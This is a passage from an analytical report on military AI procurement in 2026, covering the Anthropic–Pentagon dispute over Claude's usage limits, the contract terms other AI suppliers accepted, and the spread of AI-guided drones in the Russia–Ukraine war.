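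Palantir's legal history partly supports the defenders. In 2016 it sued the Army for refusing to consider a commercial product for its intelligence system. It won the case, and in 2019 beat Raytheon for the contract. The Army already wanted such a system, so Palantir changed who supplied it without having to create the demand. Pirate Wires, a publication friendly to the technology industry, similarly says the military has wanted targeting software like Palantir's since the Vietnam War.

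Palantir used a similar tactic in 2026, protesting that the Defense Intelligence Agency was wasting money by not considering commercial software, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which hears such complaints, lists a Palantir protest against the agency as dismissed. A dismissal can mean that the complaint failed or that the agency agreed to reconsider.

The best argument against the critics is the global pattern of arms sales. In 2025 arms revenue rose by 13 per cent at European companies in SIPRI's ranking and by 3.6 per cent at American ones. Some of the largest increases were at makers of armoured vehicles, ammunition and missiles, such as the Czechoslovak Group, which grew by 54 per cent. Russia's invasion of Ukraine can explain why European governments bought so many shells in a way that lobbying in Washington cannot.

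War and fear of war therefore explain most of the overall rise in demand. The suppliers have more influence over which products governments buy, on what terms, and how hard it is to stop buying them. Critics have a stronger case when they point to this influence than when they suggest that the companies invented the threat.

### State-owned suppliers in China and Russia

China and Russia make most of their weapons in state-owned companies with few outside shareholders, yet both are buying AI-enabled weapons. This suggests that venture capital is not the main cause of military AI spending. But state ownership leaves other pressures in place. Managers want larger budgets and promotions, regional officials want jobs, and a factory built for war needs orders when the war ends.

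These managers can also acquire political power directly, so they do not need lobbyists to reach the people who decide what to buy. In 2022 the Chinese Communist Party promoted several former arms industry executives to its Politburo, including Zhang Guoqing, who had run the weapons maker Norinco. In Russia, Sergei Chemezov, the head of the state arms group Rostec, has known President Vladimir Putin since both served in the KGB in East Germany.

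The two Russian companies in SIPRI's ranking increased their arms revenue by 21 per cent in 2025, to $45.5 billion, mostly because of the war in Ukraine. Domestic causes are easier to see in China's figures. Chinese companies' arms revenue fell in 2024, which SIPRI (2025) linked to corruption allegations that had delayed or cancelled contracts, and then grew by 3.2 per cent in 2025. An American analyst would have been wrong to read the fall as restraint by Chinese leaders who felt less threatened by the United States, or the recovery as a response to American drones.

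### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The critics' best evidence would be weapons purchases that continue after the estimated threat falls. During the Cold War, the United States kept adding Minuteman missiles after learning that there was no missile gap. There is no comparable case yet for AI-enabled weapons. The Pentagon requested its $54.6 billion even though American intelligence agencies saw no current Chinese plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, but it justified the request mainly by citing Ukraine.

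Historians may learn more from the order in which the documents were written. A military command probably had a real need if it described the problem years before any company offered a solution. A requirement that repeated the wording of a company's earlier sales presentation would suggest there was no such need.

When Microsoft's headsets made soldiers ill, the Army changed the supplier and kept the programme. It may have done so because soldiers still need the headsets, or because a programme with a $22 billion ceiling had become too difficult to end. If the Pentagon cancelled a few programmes outright after bad test results, it would be easier to believe that military need decides what it buys.

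Defenders of Palantir and Anduril say the companies are lowering costs by breaking a cartel. If so, the Pentagon should be paying less for the same capability, and the price of each drone should fall as orders grow. Showing this would take certified cost data, which the Pentagon has stopped requiring for many of the companies' products.

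## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Palantir and Anduril want the armed forces to use their products as widely as possible. Another supplier, the AI company Anthropic, makes Claude, a large language model that can analyse documents, write software and carry out tasks with little supervision. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon began moving its classified work to other companies. The dispute is the best test so far of whether a supplier can keep such limits in place when its customer believes it is in a race.

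### The contract and its two limits

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI received agreements of the same size that summer. Anthropic let military users do some things that its ordinary terms restricted, including offensive cyber operations, but it never allowed autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

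The contract contained the exclusions, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Once the company had delivered a model, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. If an officer had used Claude to direct an autonomous weapon, Anthropic might have learned of it from the press, and could then only have complained that the Pentagon had broken the contract.

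### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two.

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the same demand of every supplier, ordering "any lawful use" language to be put into all contracts for AI services within 180 days (Defense One, 2026). The order was part of an AI strategy, "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", issued by the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department. Hegseth also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. He considered moving too slowly more dangerous than using imperfect models.

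Anthropic was not accusing the Pentagon of planning to break the law, but a contract that permits "any lawful use" permits much that the company wanted to exclude. American law has few rules on either of the disputed uses. The main rule on autonomous weapons is still Directive 3000.09, which the defence secretary can rewrite. Government agencies can buy records of Americans' movements from commercial data brokers without a warrant.

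### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By the company's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

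The Pentagon then sent a final offer. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Amodei rejected the offer on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and also forbade any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Meanwhile, American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

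### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Amodei. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, commanders would have to remember which software allowed which operation and guess what the terms meant. For example, it might be unclear whether a ship's automatic missile defences counted as lethal autonomous warfare if the ship also fired on the crewed aircraft that launched the missile.

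Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer under attack would reasonably see it as a reason to buy from someone else. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, made the broader point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of essential software creates operational uncertainty.

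The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. According to the German broadcaster DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who would decide doubtful cases.

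The denial weakens the argument that Anthropic's limits would help China. The Pentagon could not fall far behind by giving up uses it did not want, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop a military operation. He complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Delay is a better argument against letting suppliers veto uses in general than against Anthropic's two limits. Replacing Claude on the classified networks took more than six months, which probably delayed the Pentagon's work more than the limits had.

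### Anthropic's case

Amodei did not object to the race. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that AI should help the United States and other democracies "defeat our autocratic adversaries". He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be important for defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to run them. Language models sometimes make confident mistakes, and a mistake about a target could kill the wrong people if nobody checks it. On this view, the limit is a safety restriction, like an aircraft maker's maximum load, rather than an attempt to control the military.

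The comparison is only partly convincing. Engineers can test how much weight a wing will bear, but there is no agreed test for whether a model is reliable enough to kill. The Pentagon also evaluates models before using them, and it knows more about combat than Anthropic does. But Anthropic trained the model and had studied how it fails, so its warning deserved to be taken seriously. A limit based on reliability should expire when the models pass suitable tests, which leaves room for a compromise.

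The company's objection to mass surveillance does not depend on the models being unreliable, and would get stronger as they improved. Agencies have long been able to collect scattered facts about millions of people, but have not had enough analysts to connect them. A model can do that cheaply, and Anthropic told the Pentagon that existing law was not written with this in mind. Critics can answer that updating the law is a job for Congress, but a company does not have to sell a service in the meantime, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

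### The courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. One law, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin heard that case in California. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk in different words. Challenges to it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

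Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The government had first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. By August it had backed away from this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She pointed to three things that did not fit a real fear of sabotage: the threat to declare the company essential, the friendly email of 4 March and the government's later interest in Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

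In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against court supervision of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation, two to one. The majority said the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk if the department or its contractors continued to use Claude, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

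The ruling depends on what it means to "manipulate" a system. The majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for good or bad reasons, so an openly declared limit could count as manipulation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, wrote in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that under the ruling the government could use a law against foreign spying to pressure any supplier whose licence terms it disliked.

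The majority's reading does solve a practical problem for the Pentagon, because cancelling its own contract with Anthropic would not stop Palantir or another contractor from building Claude into something else the Pentagon buys. But officials could have solved this by specifying which models contractors may use, without calling an American company a security risk. The ordinary meaning of the label and the law's purpose both support Henderson's reading.

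On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among the request's supporters, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. As of late November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court probably would, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

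For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its supply chain under one law but not the other, and it cannot enforce Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its military work. Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

### What the other suppliers signed

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits and that the Pentagon had accepted them. The part of the contract that OpenAI published is less clear. It allows all lawful purposes and bars using its models to direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Existing policy does not require a person to approve each strike, so this clause adds little to the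 Pentagon's own restrictions.

OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so a later defence secretary could not loosen the limits by rewriting the directive. It also kept its models on cloud servers, where it could run its own safety checks, and did not allow the Pentagon to install them on drones. Anthropic had no such technical controls. These controls may matter more in practice than a strongly worded promise, although a model on a server can still send instructions to a drone with a working radio link. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a message to his staff.

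After several days of criticism, Altman conceded that the announcement had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the contract. The new wording prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data bought from companies. This covers much of what Anthropic had wanted, though the word "intentional" could still allow an agency to gather data on Americans while looking for something else.

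xAI had accepted all lawful uses before the ultimatum expired. Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, describe plans to put its model, Grok, on both classified and unclassified networks. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April for any lawful government purpose. According to press accounts, the contract says that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

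| Supplier | General rule | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company's usage policy | Excluded | Mass surveillance excluded |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Excluded where law or policy requires human control | Intentional surveillance excluded |
| Google (reported) | Any lawful government purpose | Discouraged without appropriate human oversight | Mass surveillance discouraged without appropriate human oversight |
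| xAI | All lawful uses | No published limit | No published limit |

OpenAI therefore kept most of the surveillance limit but little of the weapons limit. Google's reported terms mention both subjects, but the word "appropriate" is as vague in them as in Directive 3000.09.

### Why one refusal may change little

A supplier that refuses gives up revenue, and if a rival takes the contract, the military can do the same things anyway. Suppose four companies each value keeping a limit at $300 million, and the Pentagon has $400 million of profitable work to divide among those that drop it. All four would prefer to refuse together, which keeps the limit and leaves each $300 million better off, than to sign together, which ends the limit and earns each $100 million. But a company that signs while the others refuse gets the whole $400 million, and one that refuses while the others sign gets nothing.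 Each therefore does better by signing, whatever it expects the others to do.

Solving this collective-action problem requires companies that care about the limit. Altman said OpenAI did, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Nothing suggests that xAI cared, and the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier with a good enough model. Even an agreement among all the companies might have failed, because Hegseth could have tried to compel one of them under the Defense Production Act.

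Events mostly fit this account. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic by September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow. Anthropic's competitors gained the most, because they picked up its customer without having to persuade anyone of a new threat from China.

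The substitution was slower and less complete than the simple model predicts. The Pentagon needed months to replace software that Hegseth had said many others could supply. The government also kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos, which the company offered for finding and fixing security flaws. News reports in April said the National Security Agency had begun using it. A supplier with a clearly better product has some bargaining power, at least until its rivals catch up.

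The refusal may also have improved the terms of OpenAI's contract. OpenAI added its surveillance clause only after Anthropic had made the subject front-page news. OpenAI's own staff and customers were complaining too, so Anthropic does not deserve all the credit, but they would have had much less to complain about without the public dispute. The military kept its access to AI even though at least one contract became stricter.

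Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company feared that the full set of measures against it would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the supply-chain designation. Lin's injunction limited the damage, and the publicity helped Claude reach the top of Apple's American download chart. Even so, other suppliers have seen that refusing a contract term can put their civilian business at risk, which is a form of deterrence by punishment.

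### Google in 2018 and 2025

Google had faced a similar choice over its work on Project Maven. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract. It also published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

The Pentagon did not punish Google for withdrawing from Project Maven, and did not need to, because other companies continued the work. In 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

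Other AI companies also relaxed their rules. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November. Google dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, justified the new principles by citing a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. The Pentagon gives the same reason for wanting fewer limits.

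Google's promise had lasted almost seven years, while the company's military work was small and the Pentagon had less use for its models. When Google was negotiating its classified agreement in April 2026, hundreds of employees again asked their managers to refuse, but this time the company signed.

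## AI-guided drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Ukraine has had much less time than the Pentagon to debate what software should do in a weapon. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion with a larger army in February 2022, and the war was still going on in December 2026. Drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, gave a figure of 95 per cent in September while calling for an "Army of Robots".

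Most of these drones still have a human pilot. AI has spread among them mainly because jamming keeps cutting the pilot off.

### From jamming to autonomy

The most common attack drone is a small quadcopter with a camera and an explosive charge. Its pilot steers by watching the video feed, so soldiers call it a first-person-view (FPV) drone. Jammers drown out the pilot's signal by broadcasting noise on the frequencies the drone uses. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, CSIS, March 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so the pilot loses control in the last few seconds, when steering matters most.

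Software can take over from the pilot in the last seconds of an attack, when jamming may cut the link to the drone. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a camera and small computer that cost about $50 to $100 and fit most first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot flies to the area, finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck, one algorithm tracks it as it moves, and another flies the drone into it. If the pilot locks on from outside the jammer's range, the jammer can no longer stop the attack. Another Ukrainian system, VGI-9, can also hold a drone's speed, height and direction while it crosses a jammed area.

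Fibre-optic cable protects drones from jamming without AI. The drone unreels the cable as it flies, and the pilot's commands travel through it, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that fibre-optic drones have grown from about a fifth to 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses. Jamming therefore does not make autonomy inevitable. The cable's weight limits the drone's range and the explosives it can carry, but the pilot stays in control until impact.

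Russia has added target-tracking software to the Molniya drone, one of its cheapest aircraft, which volunteers first built from foam and plywood in garages. The operator locks onto a target, and the drone carries on alone if the link fails, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, another study by Bondar, from April 2026. The software follows a moving patch of contrast and does not recognise what the object is. Every mass-produced version of the Molniya now has this feature.

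Russian engineers removed the link to the operator altogether from another drone, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in V2Us recovered in June and July 2025, but none in those recovered in October and November. The newer ones have no signal to jam, and operators cannot intervene. They navigate using onboard sensors instead of GPS and search for targets with an image-recognition program.

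Defenders have answered with decoys, camouflage and interceptor drones. Human pilots flew the first Ukrainian interceptors, and AI has since assisted in dozens of strikes on Shahed-type drones, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against cities. A *New York Times* report by Maria Varenikova, reposted by JL (2026), dates the first AI-assisted strikes to November 2025. Russia now mixes decoys with jet-powered drones, which are faster and harder to catch. Of the 77 drones it launched overnight on 2 December 2026, 52 were jet-powered (Rannou, 2026, *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 107, across Ukraine over past day*).

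Later that day, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people and damaging apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy. In NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), the Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov explained that one jamming system over the capital blocks GPS and another blocks radio control. The drones had to find targets with their own software, so they hit the city more or less at random. Jamming may have protected the buildings Russia wanted to hit and put others at risk, but Russia chose to send the drones to a crowded city.

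The analyst Ivan Luzghin, cited by Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, thinks Russia made these attacks in daylight so that it could see what the drones had hit from videos residents posted, and use them to calibrate its guidance software. This is an inference from the timing. Daytime attacks also frighten more people, and Russia may have wanted both results.

### What the software does and what people decide

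| Task | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Compares the camera's view with stored maps when GPS fails | Plan the route |
| Target lock | Follows a chosen target through the last stretch | Choose the target |
| Target recognition | Marks vehicles and people, on average from 1 km away | Check the result and decide whether to attack |
| Coordination | Shows commanders where drones are and what they see | Assign drones to missions |
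| The whole attack | Finds and strikes targets in Russia's V2U | Launch the drone and set its mission |

The first four rows describe ordinary practice. One FPV strike still takes three to six people, including a pilot for each drone, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine's main coordination software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and now helps manage about 400 types of drone. According to Bondar's 2025 study, true swarms, in which drones divide the work among themselves, were still limited to small experiments.

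A drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen is an AI-enabled weapon but not an autonomous one. Ukrainian officials describe this as keeping a human in the loop, which is accurate until the drone locks on. If jamming then cuts the link, the pilot cannot call off the attack when a civilian car pulls alongside or a soldier tries to surrender. The pilot still decides whether to attack, but has to do so earlier and with less information.

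The V2U probably meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. In April 2026 Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system". Bondar and Mande were more cautious in mid-2026, writing that nobody had fielded true autonomy from start to finish and that Russia had come closest. The latest V2Us have no modem, which is good evidence that no operator guides them. An incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians and then attacked, is weaker evidence. It happened before Russia is known to have removed the modems, so an operator could have redirected the drones.

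The best-known Ukrainian case is also uncertain. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone company owner, told *New Scientist* in June 2026 that ten of his company's drones had flown to Russian positions near Bakhmut two years earlier, set to attack whatever they found. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators who later flew over the area found that the drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that the company has not repeated the trial. There was no video of the attack, so Kokhanovskyy's account is unconfirmed, and he has a commercial interest in the drones.

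Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026), published by UNITED24 Media, an outlet that the Ukrainian state supports. But Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons, so the ministry could easily change its rule. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, called the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine.

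Soldiers have their own reasons to keep people involved. A representative of DevDroid, a Ukrainian maker of remotely controlled machine guns, told the BBC that the company uses AI to find and track people but leaves out automatic firing because Russian and Ukrainian soldiers may wear the same uniform (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, 2025). Fear of killing their own side may restrain armies more reliably than a ministry rule, but it does not protect civilians in enemy territory.

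### Production and hit rates

Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and planned to build 7 million in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Most are small. In August, Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) put the output of long-range drones at about 300 a day. Snake Island Institute's *Def Tech by the Numbers* (2026) acknowledges that Ukraine keeps some of the data secret, so outsiders cannot properly check these totals.

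Russia made 2.5 times as many drones in 2024 as in 2023, and then increased production of long-range drones fivefold in less than a year, according to Military Times' *Behind attacks on Ukrainian cities, Russia is building a drone empire* (2025). Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025, compared with 222 missiles. In September 2025, it launched about 2,200 of the second model of the Molniya and 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated attack drone. A Lancet costs about $50,000, while the first Molniyas reportedly cost $300.

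The share of drones with AI guidance is much less clear. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of that year's production. The share has probably grown considerably since then, because guidance modules are cheap and many manufacturers now install them. In August 2026 the trade site Unmanned Airspace reported that the defence ministry wanted every drone at the front to use computer vision and AI. The ministry has not said how close it is to that target.

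The most widely quoted hit rates come from Bondar's 2025 study. Her interviewees said that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Some of them worked for companies that sell such systems, but people from several military organisations agreed with the figures. Bondar describes the improvement as three to four times, which is true only if the starting rate is 20 per cent. She also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without the software. For a pilot who already hits 40 per cent of targets, a rate of 75 per cent would be less than twice as good.

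The software is worth buying even if these claims are exaggerated. *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) gives a price of $400 for one model of FPV drone. If guidance adds $100 to that price, raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent would cut the cost per hit from about $2,670 to about $670. The guidance would pay for itself even if it raised the hit rate only to 19 per cent.

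More recent claims mostly concern interceptors. UNITED24 Media, a state-backed source, reports success rates "as high as 95%" for interceptors with AI assistance, but this is a best case. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine's overall rate against jet-powered drones had reached only 55% by September 2026. A high success rate may not last long once a new generation of drones appears.

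### Arming during a war

Ukrainian engineers can examine the wreckage of Russian drones, and soldiers learn within weeks whether a countermeasure works. During the missile gap, by contrast, American analysts argued for years about Soviet missiles that hardly existed. Physical evidence also makes it easier to show that one side is reacting to the other. For example, the V2U drone's lack of a modem is hard to explain except as a response to jamming.

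The security dilemma explains little about Ukraine's drone programme, because Russia had already invaded and Ukraine did not have to infer a threat from Russian arms purchases. Ukraine justifies its weapons as self-defence. The drones also make up for a shortage of soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes a front line that machines increasingly hold. A government already at war and short of soldiers has much less reason to wait for perfect software than one preparing for a war that may never happen.

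Arms companies can benefit from warnings about a threat even when the threat is real. UNITED24 Media's *Tech Force Ukraine* reports that a manufacturers' association warned in October 2025 of falling behind "Moscow's centralized industrial machine" unless the industry expanded. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the BBC that thousands of AI systems with more independence could be in place by the end of 2026. The deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said that no such system existed yet, though some devices had parts of one.

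Russia is also creating groups with a lasting interest in drones. State arms companies sponsor drone competitions where schoolchildren can earn extra exam points, and some students help build or test drones with military uses. The government expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, who will still want work when the war ends.

Attempts at restraint have been weak. Russia and Ukraine have no agreement on AI-guided drones, and Ukraine's rule on human verification does not bind Russia. Western governments have tried to stop Russia from buying advanced electronics, with limited success. Of 705 AI-related components that investigators identified in Russian drones, more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. Most were ordinary commercial parts that are difficult to control. Some of the new guidance systems run on small computers that cost about $100.

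### Could drones deter another invasion?

Deterrence failed in 2022, before either army had many AI-guided drones, so that failure is weak evidence about whether the drones could prevent a second invasion after a ceasefire.

The argument that AI-guided drones could deter Russia relies on deterrence by denial, which means convincing an attacker that it would fail. A Ukrainian official told a NATO conference that Ukraine plans to widen the zone in which its weapons can hit Russian forces from 20 kilometres behind the front to 100. A truck crossing it at 50 kilometres an hour would then be exposed for two hours instead of 24 minutes. Russia would struggle to gather an invasion force within that zone unnoticed, or to supply one that had broken through. Soldiers can learn to use the drones' guidance software in a day or less, so Ukraine could also train many reservists quickly.

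Russia has kept attacking despite knowing for years how dangerous the front is, which suggests that its leaders will accept losses that would deter most governments. Russian drones also make it dangerous for Ukraine to move troops and supplies to a threatened part of the front. A stronger front line does not stop Russia from bombing cities, just as beach defences in Taiwan would not stop a blockade.

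Ukraine's long-range drones add some deterrence by punishment. One type, the Lyutyi, is reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. These attacks have not persuaded Russia to end the war, but a government deciding whether to start a new war might weigh the loss of refineries differently from a government already years into one. If a ceasefire lasts, it will be hard to tell how much the drones contributed, because exhaustion and foreign security guarantees would also discourage another attack.

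Critics worry, with some reason, that cheap drones prolong wars by letting both sides keep fighting after they run short of soldiers and expensive missiles. Drones help Ukraine hold its line with few infantry, and they let Russia attack cities every night affordably. But they are only one reason the war has lasted so long. The First World War also settled into years of stalemate without them. A shorter war is not always better, since without drones this one might have ended sooner in a Russian victory. The war is also still expensive, even though each drone is cheap. Ukraine's defence ministry said it needed $120 billion for its 2026 strategy.

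The criticism is stronger in a war that neither side can win. If drones make the losses from every advance too high, each government may still hope that the next version will break the deadlock, and put off a settlement while it waits. In Euromaidan Press (2025), Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, warned that the first side to achieve a breakthrough in AI might gain an insurmountable advantage from about 2027. A government that believes this has more reason to keep spending than to compromise.

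### Spread to other armed forces

Foreign companies use the war to test their drones. When the American company Skydio sent its X2 drones to Ukraine, Russian jamming defeated them because their radios could not switch frequencies. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement, and the company has shipped about 1,000 drones there. Shield AI, another American firm, tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone against seven powerful jammers. The drone then flew into Russian-held territory and found an air defence battery, which Ukrainian forces hit with rockets. Ukraine ordered more than 200 drones from Shield AI, which could make 120 a year at the time.

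These companies improve their products and gain a combat record to show buyers, which no test range can provide, although they choose which successes to publicise. Ukraine gets weapons and engineers in return, so the arrangement is fairer than the common description of Ukraine as a laboratory suggests.

Ukraine's footage may prove more valuable than its drones, because developers need many examples to train software that recognises targets. By 2024 Ukraine had collected about 2 million hours of drone video. Its defence ministry gives developers access to some of its data through two platforms, Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs. Forces News, a British military broadcaster, reported in 2026 that Ukraine was offering to share its data with Britain and other allies, and that Britain was paying for an AI centre inside the Ukrainian defence ministry. Software trained on data from this war may perform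 less well in a jungle, at sea, or against an army with different vehicles.

European money has also expanded Ukraine's drone industry. Germany financed 50,000 drones from the company whose $400 model destroyed the Russian helicopter. The American army has taken an interest in Delta. The army's secretary, Dan Driscoll, told senators that the system joined every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network. In May 2026 the army held an event where suppliers worked on connecting their own products.

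Russia has also had help. Iran developed the Shahed drone, which Yemen's Houthi movement first used against Saudi Arabia in 2019, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. Russia now makes its own version, the Geran, and keeps redesigning it. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is committed to advancing drone technology* describes another close copy, the Garpiya, and says Russia is giving it new targeting systems to make it more autonomous. Iran could therefore get back an improved version of the design it exported.

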